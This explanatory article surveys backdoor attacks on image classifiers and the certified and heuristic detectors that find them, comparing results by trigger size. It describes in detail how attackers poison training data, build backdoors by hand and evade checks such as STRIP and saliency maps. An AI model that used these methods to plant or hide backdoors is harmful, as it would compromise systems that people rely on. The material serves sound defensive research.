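# Certified and heuristic detection of backdoor triggers in neural networks, by trigger size

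## Backdoors, triggers and the ways to measure a trigger's size

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer when the input has a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The attacker chooses in advance the label that triggered pictures should receive, called the target class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the earliest attack of this kind. One of its examples is a traffic-sign classifier that works well on ordinary signs but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when there is a yellow Post-it note on it.

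Backdoor detectors are either certified or heuristic. A certified detector has a proven condition under which it must flag an attack. A heuristic detector, such as one that tries to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation, is supported by measured results but has no such proof. How well either kind works depends on the size of the trigger, which researchers measure in several conflicting ways.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

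The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) did this to small networks that recognise handwritten digits, using MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 grey-scale training images of 28 by 28 pixels. They picked 20% of the images at random, overwrote a 3×3 block in one corner of each with white, changed the labels of those images to a randomly chosen target digit, and trained the network from scratch on the mixture.

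The training procedure stays the same. It adjusts the network's weights until the network's answers fit the labels. The stamped images show different digits but share a label and a white square, so the easiest way to fit them is to associate the square with the label. Of the 45 networks that Pham and Sun poisoned, 33 ended up with a backdoor whose attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, reached 80%. The other twelve either put every image in the target class or responded to the square too rarely. Pham and Sun excluded images that a network already assigned to the target class without a trigger. Otherwise, with ten digits, a clean network would seem to have a success rate of about 10%.

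Gu and colleagues reduced the trigger to a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner is dark in the clean images. They ran the attack for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. At most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. A customer who checks such a network on held-out clean images finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains the pixel.

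An attacker who holds the trained network can also change its weights directly. Gu and colleagues did this to strengthen a backdoor that retraining had weakened. They planted the backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs, then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. They then went back to the US network, found the neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful customer might notice.

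An attacker can build a backdoor into a network by hand, without training. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of formal checks on deployed networks, describes one that uses a small detector with an output of 0 or 1. An output of 1 shifts all the class scores by one position, so every answer is wrong. The detector reacts to the computing environment, such as the machine's numerical precision, and in one variant also to the brightness of the top-left pixel. When the environment alone activates the detector, the image contains no trigger, so no measure of trigger size applies.

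### Kinds of trigger

The white square is a patch trigger, which overwrites a connected region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. Pham and Sun define a patch by its height, width and position, with no limit on the pixel values inside it. They assume that the attacker puts the same patch in the same place on every image.

An additive trigger changes each image x to x + v, where v is the same small change to many or all pixels. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), which introduced the first certified detector of backdoored models, used random noise for v in some attacks and a faint chessboard pattern in others. On two of the paper's datasets, the chessboard pattern changed no pixel value by more than 3 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

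A blended trigger mixes a pattern τ into an image x to produce (1 − α)x + ατ, where α is the mixing rate. At α = 0.1, each pixel is 10% pattern and 90% original image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea.

Warped triggers distort an image without adding content to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random displacements for a 4×4 grid of control points, interpolates them into a smooth field over the whole image, and uses that field to take each pixel's value from a slightly displaced location. At first, the networks learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images that were warped with randomly altered fields but correctly labelled, which taught the networks to respond only to the chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, a dataset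 of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was 99.55%.

All of these apply one fixed rule to every image. With an input-specific trigger, the attacker computes a new pattern for each image, as in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020). Pham and Sun exclude most such triggers from their proofs. A pattern that can vary freely between images is hard to distinguish from an adversarial example, which is a small change computed to make a network without a backdoor err on one image. Ruling out every input-specific trigger would require ruling out adversarial examples too, which is a much harder problem.

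Physical triggers are also hard to describe with a fixed number of pixels. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary pair of reading glasses as one of their triggers against face recognition, and the glasses cover more or fewer pixels as the wearer moves. Gu and colleagues used stickers on stop signs, and scaled the sticker in each training image to the size of the sign.

### Three measures of size

Side length is the simplest measure, but it suits only square patches. Trigger area is the number or share of pixels that the trigger changes. Perturbation magnitude is the Euclidean (L2) distance between an image and the same image with the trigger, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

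If a trigger shifts n values by the same amount a, its magnitude is a√n. For a square patch of side s on a colour image, n is 3s², so the magnitude is about 1.73 × a × s. Doubling the side doubles the magnitude and quadruples the area. The table gives the magnitudes of five triggers on a 32×32 colour image, calculated with this formula. The calculation for the blended trigger assumes that its pattern differs from the image by 0.4 at each value.

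| Trigger | Values changed | Trigger area | Shift per value | Perturbation magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 patch | 12 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3×3 patch | 27 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 10×10 patch | 300 | 9.8% | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Blended pattern, α = 0.1 | 3,072 | 100% | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Faint additive pattern | 3,072 | 100% | 0.0135 | 0.75 |

The faint additive pattern is among the largest triggers in the table by area but the smallest by magnitude. It shifts each value by 0.0135, between three and four of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see. The blended pattern and the 3×3 patch have similar magnitudes, although the blended pattern covers more than a hundred times as many pixels.

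The limit of 0.75 matters because Xiang and colleagues tested their guarantee mainly on additive triggers up to that magnitude. A patch can stay under the limit only if it is faint. A 3×3 patch can change each of its values by at most 0.14, and a 10×10 patch by at most 0.043, so a bold black-and-white sticker of either size far exceeds the limit. Even a single pixel, the smallest possible trigger by area, can exceed it. The bright pixel on the MNIST digits has a magnitude of 1 if it goes from black to white, and the 3×3 white square in a black corner has a magnitude of 3.

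Resolution also changes the comparison. On a 224×224 colour image, the same 3×3 patch still has a magnitude of 2.6 but covers only 0.02% of the picture. A magnitude of 0.75 spread evenly over all 150,528 values shifts each by 0.0019, just under half of one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary file would round it away. The visual meaning of a magnitude limit therefore depends on the image format.

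The magnitude of a patch also depends on the image beneath it, since a white square on a white wall changes nothing. The theorem of Xiang and colleagues therefore uses the largest magnitude over a set of sample images. Warps are harder to measure, because the same bend can alter a sharp edge a good deal while hardly altering a clear sky. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) define a trigger as a function that moves an image by no more than a small distance and produces the target class with high probability. They don't specify how to measure that distance, and they concede that for warps one cannot always find a measure under which the change is small.

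An attacker who wants a small trigger may have to poison more of the training data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, a paper on a certified detector of poisoned training images, found that with little poisoning the attack success rate fell to around 20% once the trigger's magnitude dropped below 0.8. They had to poison 10% of the training set to bring the rate back above 90%. A 2×2 patch was enough on two of the datasets that Xiang and colleagues used, but on a third, of house numbers, they enlarged it to 3×3 to make sure that the network learned it. The smallest trigger size that works varies with the dataset and the kind of trigger.

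A backdoor also may not have a single trigger size, because it may respond to triggers other than the one planted. Abad and colleagues planted backdoors with known triggers, then searched for other changes to an image that push the network's internal features in the same direction. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, these substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The search tailors the change to each image, a method that also works on networks without backdoors. Measuring the direction of the features helps to tell whether a substitute uses the backdoor, though probably not in every case. If the finding holds, a backdoor planted with a 3×3 square may also respond to a faint pattern over the whole image, and a test that misses the square could still find the backdoor through the pattern.

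### Who controls training, and what the defender holds

The weakest attacker can only supply training data. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a data-collection team who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 gave their face-recognition system a backdoor with an attack success rate above 90%.

Gu and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who trains the network. The customer either specifies an architecture and gets back trained weights, or downloads a finished network and adapts it to a new task. In both cases the attacker may alter the data, the training settings and the weights, as long as the network keeps the agreed architecture and passes the customer's accuracy check.

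Nguyen and Tran sort defences by where the defender can intervene. A defender who controls training can search the data for poisoned examples. Lin and colleagues do this by briefly training a preliminary model on the suspect data and using it, together with a small set of images known to be clean, to examine each training example. A defender who runs a deployed model can examine the incoming images, some of which may carry the trigger.

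Xiang and colleagues designed their detector for the defender in the hardest position, who has only the finished model and relatively few clean images. In most of their experiments the defender had 5,000 clean images, though they also tried 100 per class. They add that such a defender cannot have an accurate clean model for the same task, because anyone who had one would use it instead. They allow the attacker to control all of training, whereas Lin and colleagues allow only data poisoning. Neither paper covers attacks with several triggers or several target classes.

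### What a guarantee can state

Proofs about backdoors come in four forms, and it is easy to take one for another:

1. The detector will flag this model if the attack on it meets a stated condition.
2. The detector will flag this input if its trigger meets a stated condition.
3. No trigger of this size exists for this model.
4. No trigger of this size can change this prediction.

CBD, the detector of Xiang and colleagues, has a guarantee of the first form. It applies only when the perturbation magnitude is below an upper limit, which is higher for triggers that keep working under random noise. RPP, the method of Lin and colleagues, has a guarantee of the second form, and its main condition is that the magnitude is above a lower limit. Making a trigger fainter can therefore bring it within CBD's guarantee but take it outside RPP's.

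The defender cannot check the condition in either case, because it depends on a trigger that the defender does not have. The guarantee is still useful when the detector raises no alarm. If the detector must flag every attack that meets the condition, then no such attack is present, though an attack that does not meet the condition may well be.

Pham and Sun aim at the third form. They fix a patch shape, say 3×3, and a success rate, say 90%, and try to show that no patch of that shape reaches that rate, whatever its pixel values or position. They combine formal verification, meaning mathematical reasoning about everything the network could output, with statistical sampling of test images. The sampling leaves a small chance that the conclusion is wrong. The proof can fail even on a clean network, because a patch may happen to send most images to one class without anyone having planted it. The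 proof does not cover blended or warped triggers, or patches that work less often than the chosen rate.

Guarantees of the fourth form come from randomised smoothing, which studies a model's answers over many randomly perturbed copies of the input or the training data, or uses those answers to replace the original one. Each guarantee covers one prediction, so a model may give a provably stable answer on one picture and an unprotected one on the next. A stable answer does not show that the model is free of a backdoor.

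### Hits, false alarms and certified hits

A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models, or of triggered inputs, that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Researchers usually count only attacks that work. For example, Xiang and colleagues required an attack success rate of at least 90% before including a model in their main test of the guarantee. A high true positive rate is therefore little evidence that a detector catches weak or half-learned backdoors.

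The certified true positive rate is the share of tested attacks that satisfy the condition under which detection is proved. Experimenters can compute it because they made the attacks and know the triggers. On the house-number images, Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks with additive triggers of magnitude up to 0.75. At the best setting, 42 of them (84%) met the condition, and the detector flagged all 50, including the eight that did not meet it. If the proof is sound, the certified rate cannot exceed the true positive rate. The certified rate also depends on which attacks the experimenters chose, and a set of bold patches would give a different figure from a set of faint patterns.

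A detection guarantee is meaningful only with a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flags every model catches every attack. Xiang and colleagues make this point and pair their detection theorem with one that bounds the false positive rate. Both theorems depend on the alarm threshold. Lowering it widens the range of attacks that the detector is guaranteed to flag, but also causes it to flag more clean models.

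Even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. The measured rates are also uncertain, because clean models take time to train and samples are therefore small. Xiang and colleagues trained 50 clean models per dataset for their main test, and on two of the four datasets none of the 50 set off an alarm. At 95% confidence, zero in 50 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 6%.

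## Finding visible triggers by eye and with simple checks

A person can spot a trigger by eye only if some of the images they inspect contain it. Inspection therefore suits a defender who has the training data or sees the images sent to a running model. A user who has only the model has no such images, whatever the trigger's size, and can at best inspect candidate triggers reconstructed from the model. Participants did this in a small study in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020).

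### How many images to look at

Suppose a share p of the training images carries the trigger, and a reviewer looks at n images drawn at random. The chance that at least one of them carries the trigger is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. At two seconds an image, the reviewer needs 10 minutes if p is 1% (about 300 images) and 100 minutes if p is 0.1% (about 3,000 images). The insider attack of Chen, Liu and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, so the reviewer would have to look at about 36,000 images, which would take 20 hours.

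Reviewers also overlook some triggers. If they notice only a fraction d of the triggers in the images they view, the number of images they need to view rises to 3/(p × d). A reviewer who notices one trigger in five needs to view 1,500 images at p = 1% and 15,000 at p = 0.1%, which takes more than eight hours. Trigger size affects this number only through d.

Poisoned images are easier to spot when the dataset is sorted by label. An attacker who relabels images puts them all in the target class, so with ten equal classes, poisoning 1% of the dataset makes up about 9% of that class. A reviewer who checks thirty images from each class still looks at 300 in total and has about the same chance of seeing a poisoned one as with a random sample of 300. But about three odd images now appear among thirty with the same label, instead of being scattered among all 300.

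### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran measured how often people overlook triggers. They took 25 traffic-sign images, made a triggered copy of each, explained the attack to 40 people, and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. They did this for five kinds of trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each.

| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Clean images judged triggered |
|---|---|---|
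| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Striped pattern (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Added reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% |

People missed the patch more often than the patterns that cover the whole image, so a larger trigger area seems to have made triggers easier to spot. The warp also covers the whole image but adds nothing to it, and people missed more than a third of the warped signs. The ones they caught tended to have a visible fault, such as an outline that should have been round but was not quite.

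False alarms matter as much as misses. A reviewer with these error rates who checked 300 images, three of them warped, would flag about two of the warped images and about 52 clean ones. If those three carried the patch instead, the reviewer would probably flag all three and 18 clean images. A real reviewer would probably do worse, because half the images in the study carried a trigger and the participants knew what kind to expect.

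Attackers have since made triggers that people cannot see. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five. There were 200 groups for each dataset, and the participants had been told what triggers typically look like. Their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the 80% expected from guessing, so looking at more images does not help against such a trigger.

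### Checking the labels

Many poisoned images have a wrong label, which a reviewer can notice without noticing the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) made this quick to check by shrinking the images in a suspicious group and tiling them into a mosaic. The mosaic of one group labelled as speed limits consisted of stop signs, each with a note stuck on it. They also averaged the images in each group, and the average of one group labelled 0 showed a 9. Trigger size hardly matters here, because the label is wrong whether the trigger is one pixel or a large sticker.

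A defender can automate the check by removing the suspicious group, training a new network on the remaining data, and having it classify the removed images. This requires a complete extra training run. If the group is clean, the new network should mostly agree with the labels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with 15% of each target class poisoned. In the poisoned groups, the new network classified 90% to 98% of the images as the digit they actually showed, and at most 5% as the digit on their label. In clean groups, it agreed with the label for 57% to 97% of the images.

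Label checks fail against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to correctly labelled images. The invisible triggers in the five-image test work this way, and Lin and colleagues list four other clean-label attacks.

### Clusters and outliers inside the network

The suspicious groups come from activation clustering, the main method in the paper by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each label separately, the defender then compresses the activations to ten numbers per image and splits the images into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each image to the nearer of two centres. A poisoned stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign should have different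 activations from a genuine speed limit sign, because the network gives it that label based on stop-sign features plus the trigger instead of speed-limit features.

K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is poisoned, most quickly by comparing their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the two groups usually held about 85% and 15% of the images. Clean classes mostly split closer to half and half, but two out of ten split 70 to 30. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which adapts the method to medical images, flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. That rule would wrongly flag the smaller group in both of the clean classes that split 70 to 30 in the 2018 figures.

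With 10% of each digit class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the stop signs poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits got only 58.6% right, so the method depends on a network that has already learned the backdoor. These image tests used visible triggers, a pattern of inverted pixels and a sticky note. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that the groups do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images.

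Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, had better results with single pixels. Their method also starts from a network trained on the suspect data:

1. For each label, take the vector of internal features that the network computes for each image, and subtract the average vector for that label.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most.
3. Score each image by the square of its component along that direction.
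4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

To use spectral signatures, the defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and remove one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, the defender discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Accuracy on clean images still stayed at about 92% to 93%. Because the method removes the same number of images whether or not any are poisoned, the defender can use it to clean a dataset but not to find out whether anyone poisoned it.

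One trigger was a brown pixel added to pictures of cars that were labelled as cats. With 250 such pictures, the attack success rate was 83.3%. The method removed all but 24 of them, and retraining cut the rate to 0.2%. With 500 pictures, the rate started at 92%, and the method removed every one. Pictures of planes with a grey pixel were harder to remove. Of 250, 57 remained, but the backdoor had been weak, with a success rate of 74.2%, and retraining cut that to 2%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, whenever the attack success rate reached 90%, no more than four poisoned images remained. The method seems to depend more on the strength of the backdoor than on the size of the trigger.

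Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the features in any direction within each group. The average features of the two groups must be at least σ√(6/ε) apart. That is about 11σ at ε = 5% and 24σ at 1%, so the condition is harder to meet when the attacker poisons fewer images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate on models of program code with only 1% of the data poisoned. The condition applies to the features of a trained network, and training is not guaranteed to produce a wide enough gap for a given trigger, so spectral signatures remain a heuristic detector.

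The method still serves as a filter. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses it to screen their own images.

### Checks on incoming images

A defender who runs the model can check each arriving image with a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most affected the network's output. For a patch trigger, the hottest region is often the patch. SentiNet automates this check by cutting out the hottest region and pasting it onto clean images with known labels. If the network then mislabels most of these images with high confidence, the region probably contains a trigger.

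*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a rival check, reports that SentiNet misses 5.74% of triggered inputs, has a false-alarm rate of 6.04%, and tends to do worse as the trigger grows. A cut-out that covers most of a clean image hides what was there, so a wrong answer no longer points to a trigger. Heat maps also fail on triggers without a location. Nguyen and Tran found that the maps for their warped images looked like those of a clean model, and in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* the maps missed the trigger regions.

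STRIP can detect an image with a trigger without knowing where the trigger is, because a strong trigger keeps working when another picture is blended over it. For each incoming image, the defender makes several copies, blends each with a different clean image, and classifies them all. In one example, a handwritten 8 blended with four other digits, one at a time, is classified quite differently each time. When the same 8 has a white square in its corner, every blend is classified as a 7.

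The defender measures this with entropy, which for each blended copy is −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it gives all classes equal probability. The defender averages the entropy over the copies and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they compute the same average for each of a set of clean images, fit a normal distribution to the results, and choose the value below which, say, only 1% of clean images should fall.

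Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on triggers of different sizes, using 100 copies per image. On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of inputs with a nine-pixel square trigger (1.15% of the image) at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed none at that rate when the trigger was a heart as large as the whole image. On CIFAR-10 it missed none with either a small or a large trigger. When they made the small CIFAR-10 trigger more transparent, STRIP still caught every triggered input at 20% to 50% opacity. At 10% opacity it missed 0.1%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. STRIP also caught a *Hello Kitty* trigger spread over the whole image at 30% opacity.

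The check is fast enough to run on every input. On a traffic-sign network, ten copies were enough and took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary classification.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the network to give random answers to blended copies of triggered images. Gao and colleagues tried this and kept an attack success rate of 99.95%, while the entropies of clean and triggered inputs became similar. But the entropies of clean images also became abnormally high, which a defender can notice without having seen a trigger. STRIP is not effective against triggers that work only on images from certain classes. Nguyen and Tran also found that warped images had much the same entropies as clean ones, because a warp stops working when the defender lays another picture over it.

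### Recent comparisons

Two recent comparisons disagree about how well these checks work, and both come from researchers who propose a competing method. In *NCCR* (2025), activation clustering scores at least 0.98 out of 1 on CIFAR-10 for a patch, a blended pattern, stripes and a reflection. STRIP scores 0.99 for the patch but only 0.65 to 0.74 for the other three, which all cover the whole image. The STRIP result is hard to reconcile with the *Hello Kitty* test. Opacity may explain some of the difference, because blending two pictures equally halves the trigger's perturbation magnitude, and a bold trigger is more likely than a faint one to still work after that.

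Lin and colleagues tested all three methods on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class has twice as many images as each of the others. Each table cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 55.6% / 1.2% | 56.1% / 16.1% | 90.2% / 18.9% |
| Blended pattern | 57.9% / 9.6% | 42.7% / 13.5% | 77.8% / 26.3% |
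| Stripes (SIG) | 62.1% / 25.2% | 66.7% / 16.3% | 88.6% / 30.7% |
| Warp | 60.0% / 8.2% | 58.3% / 6.7% | 10.5% / 33.2% |
| Input-specific | 39.5% / 1.9% | 44.1% / 9.6% | 40.2% / 22.8% |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 8.3% / 7.7% | 3.6% / 21.6% | 0.0% / 0.8% |

Here activation clustering misses a third or more of every kind of trigger, and STRIP detects stripes well, though with many false alarms. The uneven classes probably explain part of the gap. The attacker moves images from small classes into the large one, where they make up a smaller share, and both clustering and outlier scores depend on that share. When the large class had 100 times as many images as the others, the true positive rates for the patch fell to 29.7% for spectral signatures, 39.2% for activation clustering and 49.5% for STRIP. Neither comparison supports relying on one of these checks alone, but STRIP detects patches well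 in both. Trigger area makes little difference to the two methods that need the training data.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

A large trigger can be in plain view without looking suspicious. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Most of the photographs showed a volunteer wearing one of seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. They adapted three face-recognition networks to these people, with 25% of the training images poisoned. On one of the networks, VGG16, every object except the earrings had an attack success rate of at least 98%, and accuracy on clean photographs was also at least 98%.

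The earrings had a success rate of only 69%. The tattoos were about as small and reached 99%, so size doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, their success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. Face-recognition networks depend mostly on the middle of the face, so an attacker has to put the object there.

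An attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues also pasted sunglasses and bandanas digitally onto training photographs, and people wearing the real objects could then activate the backdoor. The attacks survived blurring and heavy image compression, especially with these two larger objects.

The automatic checks did badly. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, and removing those photographs lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Activation clustering found 41% to 54%, with a false positive rate of 58% to 74%. STRIP, set to a false positive rate of 5%, caught 41% of the photographs with sunglasses and 11% of those with the outline tattoo. Wenger and colleagues suggest that real objects resemble things the network already has features for, so triggered and clean photographs produce similar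 activations. They also found that the objects fade when STRIP blends in a second picture.

The unusually heavy poisoning may have contributed to these results. With ten people and a quarter of the training set poisoned, the poisoned photographs labeled with the target's name outnumber the clean ones by about three to one. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on the poisoned photographs being the minority under that label, so they might detect an attack that poisoned fewer photographs more easily, if the attack still worked.

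In this case, a human reviewer who checked eleven random photographs would have about a 96% chance of finding a poisoned one, but would see only somebody in sunglasses. The labels are more revealing, because more than two thirds of the photographs under the target's name show other people. An attacker who kept the labels correct would avoid this mismatch.

An attacker can also add an object that belongs in the scene. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses a harness as one such trigger. In its human test, 40 people saw ten images with an added harness and ten that already contained one, and had to say which were poisoned. This task is closer to a real reviewer's problem than spotting a white square, because a person can see the harness without recognising it as a trigger.

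Someone who has only the model has to guess which object is the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that tests whether a face-recognition network responds to a natural trigger and then lists likely candidates, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The real trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

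## Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A defender who has a model but no triggered images can try to reconstruct a trigger by optimisation, which researchers call trigger inversion. The defender takes some clean images and searches for a single change that makes the model assign nearly all of them to one class. A large enough change will do this in almost any classifier, so defenders usually suspect a backdoor when one class requires a much smaller change than the others. This comparison works well for small patch triggers and fails for large ones.

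### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned the comparison into a test that most later detectors either build on or compete with. Getting a clean traffic-sign network to classify every sign as a stop sign requires covering a good part of each picture. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any picture with a 4×4 white square as a stop sign, changing 16 pixels is enough. The smallest change that works for the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger.

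A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Applied to an image x, they produce

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The pattern replaces a pixel where the mask is 1, leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0, and blends with it for values in between. These in-between values let an optimiser adjust the mask in small steps. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so a solid 4×4 patch has size 16.

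For each class t, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is small when the network f assigns the changed images to class t, and the second term penalises large masks. The weight λ sets the balance. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still reach class t.

This gives one mask size per class. The defender then checks whether any of them is unusually small:

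1. Find the median mask size.
2. Find how far each class's mask size is from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD).
3. Divide each class's distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get its score. The constant makes the scores comparable to standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. Flag every class that has a mask smaller than the median and a score above 2.

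The MAD works well here because one extreme value hardly changes it, whereas the same value would inflate the standard deviation and so appear less extreme.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two had triggers covering 7%. All six had a class with a score above 3, and no class in the clean versions reached 2. In two of the backdoored face networks, the test also flagged clean classes, including 23 in a network with 1,283 classes.

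The test repeats for every class, which raises the chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 2. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the cut-off by chance. A clean network with ten classes would then have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. Fewer of the clean networks were flagged than this estimate predicts, but there were too few of them to measure a false positive rate.

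### Two examples with ten classes

Suppose a network has ten classes, and the nine clean ones need masks of size 58, 59, and so on up to 66. The table shows the target class's score for two triggers.

| | Small trigger | Large trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mask size of the target class | 9 | 60 |
| Median of all ten sizes | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Distance of the target class from the median | 52.5 | 1.5 |
| MAD | 2.5 | 2.0 |
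| 1.4826 × MAD | 3.71 | 2.97 |
| Score | 14.2 | 0.5 |

The small trigger, which could be a 3×3 patch, scores far above 2. The large one, a little smaller than an 8×8 patch, scores 0.5, so the defender misses it. Even if the optimiser reconstructed the large trigger perfectly, no threshold would single out the target class, because two clean classes have smaller masks, of 58 and 59.

In this network the cut-off is a mask size of about 54. It depends on the clean classes as well as the trigger. If the clean masks had the same median but varied five times as much, from 44 to 84, the cut-off would drop to about 24, and the defender would miss a 5×5 patch.

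Several backdoors in one network also weaken the outlier test, because each small mask makes the others less unusual. On traffic signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes each had their own trigger. The search still reconstructed all the triggers correctly, and the masks of the target classes were all smaller than those of the clean ones. A defender could therefore have noticed two groups in the list of mask sizes, even though the outlier test flagged none.

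### How large a trigger can be

Wang, Yao and colleagues measured the largest trigger their method could detect. They planted backdoors triggered by white squares from 4×4 to 16×16 in the traffic-sign network, which takes 32×32 images. Beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image, the mask of the target class was as large as those of clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for one of the face networks. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since clean classes tend to need larger masks in networks with more classes.

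In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared their own method with Neural Cleanse and with K-Arm, a faster form of trigger inversion. They poisoned 5% of the training data with square triggers from 3×3 to 22×22. For each model, they generated 500 images with reconstructed triggers and measured the label change rate, which is the share of those images that the model assigned to a single class. They counted a backdoor as detected if this rate was above 50%, and the table marks lower rates with a dash.

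| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, MNIST | K-Arm, MNIST | CatchBackdoor, MNIST | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | K-Arm, CIFAR-10 | CatchBackdoor, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| 7×7 | 63.2% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 10×10 | – | 68.0% | 65.2% | – | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 13×13 | – | – | 60.2% | – | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| 18×18 | – | – | 57.8% | – | – | 72.8% |
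| 22×22 | – | – | 56.2% | – | – | 70.2% |

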